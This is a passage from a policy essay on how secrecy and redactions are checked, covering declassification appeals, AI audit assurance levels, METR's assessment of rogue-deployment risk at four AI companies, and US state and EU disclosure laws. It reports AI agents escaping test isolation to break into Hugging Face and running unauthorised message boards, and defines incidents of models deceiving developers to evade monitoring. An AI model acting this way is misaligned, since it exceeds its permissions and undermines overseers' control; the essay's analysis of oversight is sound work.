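The panel is also slow. In the 2024 fiscal year, it decided 14 appeals and closed 44 more that were invalid or withdrawn. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that over 1,200 were still waiting in August 2026, which would take more than 85 years to decide at 14 a year. In August 2026, the panel also released 38 documents from old Justice Department files in an appeal that dated from 2008. An agency can therefore keep a document secret for many years even if the panel would reject its reasons.

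More than half of the waiting appeals are there because an agency missed a deadline. Rules that ISOO (2026) issued in August let the panel send such cases back, and an agency that failed to answer within a year then gets another year. It makes sense for the agency to look at its own documents first, but the rules set no penalty for missing the deadline twice. A more promising change requires agencies to revise their classification guides to match the panel's rulings. Researchers had complained for years that agencies kept refusing similar requests after losing appeals.

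The panel sometimes sides with agencies. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* records that in 2026 the panel upheld two CIA refusals to confirm or deny that records existed, and kept three other documents entirely secret. Unlike outsiders, the panel's members have security clearances and can ask what lies behind such a refusal. Their agreement is therefore more credible than the CIA's word alone, especially because the panel rules against agencies so often.

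New York's police reverse themselves even more often. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2024 the department received 355 appeals over requests for body-camera footage and granted 344 of them, or 97%. The department decided these appeals itself, so the figure doesn't show how often an outsider would have disagreed, and some officials may have granted appeals just to avoid a lawsuit. Still, the police seldom stood by a refusal once somebody challenged it, and the comptroller called the department's policy dramatically over-restrictive.

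### Why appeals are not a random sample

These rates come from refusals that people chose to appeal, so they don't show that 75% of classified documents, or 97% of police refusals, are unjustifiably secret. People tend to appeal the refusals they expect to overturn. Unredacted advises researchers not to appeal when an agency has cut only a few sentences. A few people also file most of the appeals. LLRX, a legal research website, counted 1,195 pending declassification appeals in 2024. Three people had filed 820 of them, including 424 from one retired air force officer. The panel then selects among the appeals, giving weight to their age, to first-time appellants and to questions it hasn't decided before.

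Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 requests, and 100 of the refusals are unjustified. Requesters can often tell which refusals look weak, so they appeal 60 of the 100 unjustified ones but only 20 of the 900 justified ones. A reviewer who never makes a mistake will reverse 60 of the 80 appealed refusals. That is 75%, about the same as the real panel's rate, although only 10% of the agency's refusals were unjustified.

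In general, if *e* is the share of refusals that are unjustified, and requesters appeal a share *a* of the unjustified ones and *b* of the justified ones, then

odds that an appeal succeeds = [*e*/(1 − *e*)] × (*a*/*b*).

In the example, *a*/*b* is 27. If it were 3, the same 75% success rate would mean that half of all refusals were wrong. If requesters appealed blindly, *a*/*b* would be 1, and the same success rate would mean that three quarters of refusals were wrong. The ratio can fall below 1 because people can't appeal against secrecy they don't know about, so an organisation that hides its worst decisions well enough will look better on appeal than it should.

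Appeals can still put a lower limit on the size of the problem. The comptroller's audit covered 5,427 requests for police footage. If all 344 successful appeals concerned those requests, the department reversed its decision on at least 6% of them. Nobody knows whether it would also have reversed the refusals that people didn't appeal.

To estimate the true rate of unjustified refusals, a reviewer has to pick refusals at random, including ones nobody has complained about. If she rechecks 100 and finds 10 unjustified, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 18%. ISOO already assesses samples of agencies' declassification decisions this way. A reviewer of AI companies could do the same with their redactions and refused requests, provided the companies kept a record of both.

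### Levels of assurance for AI

Unlike a judge inspecting a document, who can usually assume it is the right one, an AI auditor may have to find out which models a company has and whether the one she is testing is the one it uses. If the company runs a riskier model internally, an accurate audit of its best-behaved public model can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which specify how much an audit can establish and what the auditor takes on trust.

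| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What she takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks, with queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in the paperwork | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with some of the models' internal data, test logs, decision records and interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results | That her samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
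| 3. High | Years, with full access to every model and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an unknown way to defeat the checks | Several million dollars a year |

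In January 2026 they thought only the first level was immediately achievable. They expected the second to be achievable by mid-year, and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend the first as a minimum for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though they also say plainly what the cheaper audits miss.

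At the first two levels, an auditor can judge the passages a company has asked her to keep secret, but she can't rule out that it has hidden others from her. The auditor in the invented case has only a one-page summary, which falls short of even the first level.

Besides supervised work on the company's premises, Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices and letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material. The company should not be able to watch or influence the auditor's tests, a protection that the Senate's investigators lacked when they used the CIA's computers. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and an arbitrator should settle disputes. This would make silence much easier to interpret, because a company with a genuine reason could prove it to the arbitrator and avoid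 the adverse inference.

### Four companies open their doors

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to examine AI companies from the inside. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their strongest internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

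According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), this breadth and depth of access allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The terms were also better than before, though still generous to the companies:

- No company had the right to approve the public report.
- Each company received a private report and decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. It could remove details or have METR make them anonymous.
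- METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- Each company saw a draft a week before publication. METR sent this as a notice, not a request for approval, but made minor corrections and additions in response to comments.
- Any company could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it, until it had approved the use of its information.

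The last of these terms, which METR calls a silent exit, is the most worrying. If five companies joined and one left after reading a damaging private report, the public would see a report on four companies and not know there had been a fifth. If the company had visibly refused to publish instead, outsiders could at least be suspicious. METR had a practical reason for offering this term, since nobody had run such an exercise before and the companies might not have joined without it. If METR repeats the exercise, it could avoid the problem by naming the participants at the start.

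METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected the pilot's design and some of its judgements. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice if flattering claims have to meet the same standard, but readers can't check whether they did. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, though it stood by its conclusions.

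### Who pays and who chooses

When a company pays its auditor and can replace her, she has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds. They propose banning fees that depend on the audit's result and preventing auditors from relying heavily on one client. Other industries often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. There are few leading AI developers, though, and an auditor with five clients who paid equal fees would exceed that cap, since each would provide 20% of her income.

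Pooled funding would stop developers from paying their auditors directly. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and a regulator or independent body would pay the auditors from it. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But auditors may need access more than they need the fee. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and its investigators still admitted that the prospect of future invitations had influenced them.

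Random assignment addresses this more directly, because a company that doesn't choose its auditor can't reward a lenient one with more work. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Measuring a chimney's emissions twice is also easier than checking a judgement about how an AI model might behave.

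A lottery also needs enough qualified people to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on specialised safety assessments of advanced AI. Many experts own shares in the companies they would have to assess, and someone who can test a model for deception may know nothing about biological weapons. An organiser could draw the lead auditor at random from an accredited list and let her hire specialists. But if the list is short, companies will have to wait for auditors, as people who request public records already wait for government reviewers. OGIS, the federal office that mediates disputes over these requests, reports that the number of full-time freedom of information staff at 25 departments and agencies fell by 16% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, while their backlogs grew by 27%.

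The scarcity of reviewers also makes leaks more dangerous. A body that assesses four rival companies holds secrets from all four, so one break-in could expose them together. Auditors can reduce the risk by leaving the material on the companies' own systems, or by splitting it so that no single person sees everything. But if they split it, nobody may notice that a safeguard described in one file doesn't cover a model described in another.

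### The right to disagree in public

Even a well-paid, independent and competent reviewer asks the public to accept conclusions it can't check. Giving her the right to publish her disagreements would help, and she could do so without revealing a secret. For example, the auditor in the invented case could write that the company had withheld a failure rate that contradicted its summary, and this wouldn't help anyone make a toxin.

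A reviewer may still hesitate to write an unfavourable judgement if she wants to be invited back. A fixed form would make it easier to write one. The form could require her to state, for every redaction, whether she accepts the company's reason and whether the missing text affects her conclusions, along the lines of METR's four criteria. If every reviewer has to answer these questions about every company, an unfavourable answer looks less hostile.

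The public would still have to trust the answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest an official body to audit the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron. It could have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from auditors whose work proved unreliable. If the two teams disagreed, the public would learn that the question was open, which it couldn't learn from a single confident report.

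The right to disagree is the easiest of these remedies to adopt, because a company can grant it in a contract without a new institution or more experts. Pooled funding and random assignment would do more to change auditors' incentives, but they need a law or an industry-wide agreement, since a developer could otherwise refuse access to an assigned auditor it disliked. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026, and could write a right to publish disagreements and a public list of participants into the next agreements.

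## Legal duties to justify what is withheld

METR's agreements with developers last only as long as both sides want them. A statute can require a company to explain why it withholds information, even to people it would never invite to review it. California has had such a law since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. All three let the developer decide what to redact but differ in who can check that decision.

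### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of the largest AI models and places most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

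A developer may make redactions to these documents that are necessary to comply with another law or to protect:

- its trade secrets;
- its cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

It must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

If the company in the invented case published its toxin report under these rules, it might replace three pages with a note saying they contained working attack methods. A reader who noticed that the failure rates were also missing could object that the note didn't cover them. But the developer has to describe its redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception is sensible because a detailed description can give away the secret, but it also lets a company that exaggerates the danger keep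 its explanation vague.

The clause covers two of METR's four criteria for redactions, scope and justification, but not balance or materiality. A developer can therefore lawfully redact a trade secret that would change readers' opinions of the model. It must describe the redaction and give its reason, but need not tell readers how much the missing text matters.

A bigger gap is that the clause covers redactions but not omissions. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave out a lot without redacting anything. The company could publish the one-page summary it gave the auditor and never mention the forty-page report. Its main legal risk would be the word "satisfactory", because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the safeguards had failed in a third of the trials, the company would have to argue that the word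 was reasonable and used in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence. Smaller developers must obey the same ban, but the law sets no penalty for them.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The five-year rule preserves the evidence for such a case, but the law gives nobody outside the company a right to see the unredacted text, so the attorney general first needs a reason to suspect a violation. An employee may supply that reason, and SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that their employer has broken the law.

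### Who sees the full text

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's redaction clause almost word for word. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead separates what a developer tells the regulator from what it publishes. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

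| Rules | Grounds for withholding | Who sees the full text | Who can challenge a redaction | Maximum penalty for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody outside the company by right | The attorney general, by suing | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Nobody outside by right, unless the regulator adds a rule | The attorney general, by suing | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
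| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The company's hired auditor, from 2028 | The auditor can criticise it, but only the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code of practice | For published summaries, anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office, unless national security law requires redactions | The AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator |

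The state penalties may not apply when a company gives a false reason for a redaction. A company that redacts a trade secret and cites public safety has misstated its reason for secrecy, but not necessarily the risk from its model. The law would also have allowed the redaction if the company had cited trade secrecy. An attorney general could still argue that the company failed to describe its justification properly.

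California and New York require a company to explain its redactions, but neither law names anyone who can compare the explanation with the redacted text. The law firm Akerman argues more broadly that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, could partly close this gap because the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting rules, including one that would require developers to send it their frameworks.

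Illinois has gone further, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. A company must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can forbid her to take notes or copies and can make her read on its premises. This is the locked room that the auditor in the invented case could have proposed, except that an Illinois company can't refuse access altogether. The Illinois audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor should be able to report that a redaction was unnecessary.

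The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on her findings, but the company can hire a more lenient one next year. It also publishes her report "with appropriate redactions" and sends the state the same redacted copy, so a private contractor sees more than the attorney general who enforces the law. If she wrote that the company had withheld a failure rate by citing public safety, the company could try to redact the rate again, and perhaps her statement about it too, though it would have to give a reason.

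The Illinois Act exempts any unredacted copy of the audit report in the state's possession from public records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain the full report, perhaps through an investigation.

The EU's AI Office starts with much more information than California's regulators, since under the code a developer gives it the full framework and a full report on each model. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so Europeans may see less than Californians. Because the developer writes the report, the report may still omit facts. The AI Office can demand further documents under the AI Act, backed by the threat of a large fine. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A small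 fine does little to discourage concealment when detection is unlikely.

### Reports that go only to the state

The three states also require some reports that the public does not see. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for most incidents.

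California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and they did so by finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety. That is true of some reports, but the exemption covers all of them. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly account of the incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

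The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to produce it does not count.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, apparently without injuring anyone, so only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI could argue that the test was meant to elicit hacking, but a regulator could answer that nobody designed it to make the agents escape their isolation and break into another company. Outsiders can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the exemption would cover the report.

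The redaction clauses in New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and there appears to be no public case of anyone challenging a redaction under California's SB 53. Anthropic's February risk report labels each of its five redactions, which is roughly what SB 53 requires. But METR checked those labels by agreement with Anthropic, and SB 53 would not have entitled it to see the redacted text.

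### What a subpoena can obtain

A regulator can subpoena a company that has not invited outside scrutiny. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more about the investigation.

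The request for marketing materials matters because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. It can compare what a company told its customers about safety with what its staff wrote to each other at the time. METR's investigators could not do this in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI set the terms. The FTC drafts its own questions, so it could ask for emails from May about the agents' unauthorised message boards, or for records of which executives knew about the German wiki forum. It can also question those executives under oath.

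A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and the FTC has to go to court if the company still refuses. Lawyers can also withhold confidential legal advice. But a company can't withhold a document simply by declaring it dangerous, and it can't invoke the state secrets privilege, which belongs to the government.

In other ways an invited assessor can do more, such as run new tests on a model or ask a researcher in person what a strange word in a transcript means. A subpoena mostly produces documents and testimony, which an agency with few AI specialists may struggle to interpret. The public may not see the results, because the law restricts what the FTC can disclose from the material it collects. If the agency closes the case quietly, outsiders could learn less than they did from METR's limited investigation.

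*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response, "We will engage constructively with the FTC," and notes that no statement from Anthropic had appeared in the reports. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the papers for its share sale, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Anthropic also expected the government to keep scrutinising it disproportionately.

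That last warning deserves some weight because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's AI task force, and an administration could use subpoenas to punish a company it dislikes. So far there is little evidence that this has happened. OpenAI received a demand for documents on the same day, and an FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. Companies selling shares also have a legal incentive to mention every risk they can think of.

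The investigation also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR has private reports and correspondence that would show what developers removed from the public versions. If the FTC obtained them, it could check the removals without relying on the developers. But a developer that expects the government to obtain its confidential disclosures may tell METR less next time, and METR can't require it to disclose more.

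State attorneys general have their own investigative powers under consumer protection law and could use them to examine the Hugging Face attack. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states separately sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. In such a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, and a judge decides whether the reasons for withholding them are good enough.

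### The White House accord

The federal government has also tried to get outside auditors into AI companies by agreement. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The FTC investigation became public the next day (Constantin, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, 2026).

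On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for implementing the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which to apply.

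The auditors' contracts, not the deadlines, will determine what they may see and publish. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor and giving her only a one-page summary, or by giving her every transcript and forbidding her to publish anything. Companies will be negotiating these contracts in a hurry, with auditors who want the work. Publishing the access and redaction terms would at least let outsiders distinguish a thorough audit from a token one.

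A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company advertises that independent auditors have approved its safeguards, but the auditors saw almost nothing, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

### How much the law should demand

Developers can reasonably argue for keeping these duties narrow, because every office that holds unredacted reports is another place where they can leak, and the AI Office will hold reports from several rivals. Illinois avoids much of this risk by letting companies keep the documents on their own premises. The same arrangement could work for a regulator's inspectors.

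Conflicting rules are less of a problem so far. The state laws' redaction clauses are nearly identical, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the laws an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal standard that requires equivalent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

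Cost is also not a strong objection for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost a company at the $500 million threshold at most 0.12% of its yearly revenue. The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason to phase the duty in, as Illinois has done.

Resistance to broader duties has nevertheless worked. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed independent audits and other provisions from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's final law also left out audits and set lower fines than the original proposal.

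Critics of broad safety exceptions can point to the police, whose generous and rarely checked exemptions led to refusals that were often overturned on appeal. The AI laws have the same weakness, because none of the three states defines "public safety" and the developer is the first to apply the term. The word "necessary" sets a stricter test than the police usually face, and a judge could enforce it firmly, but only if a case reached court.

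Illinois could fix much of this with a short amendment barring companies from redacting the auditor's opinion of their redactions. Publishing a sentence such as "the company did not need to remove this table" would not help anyone make a toxin.
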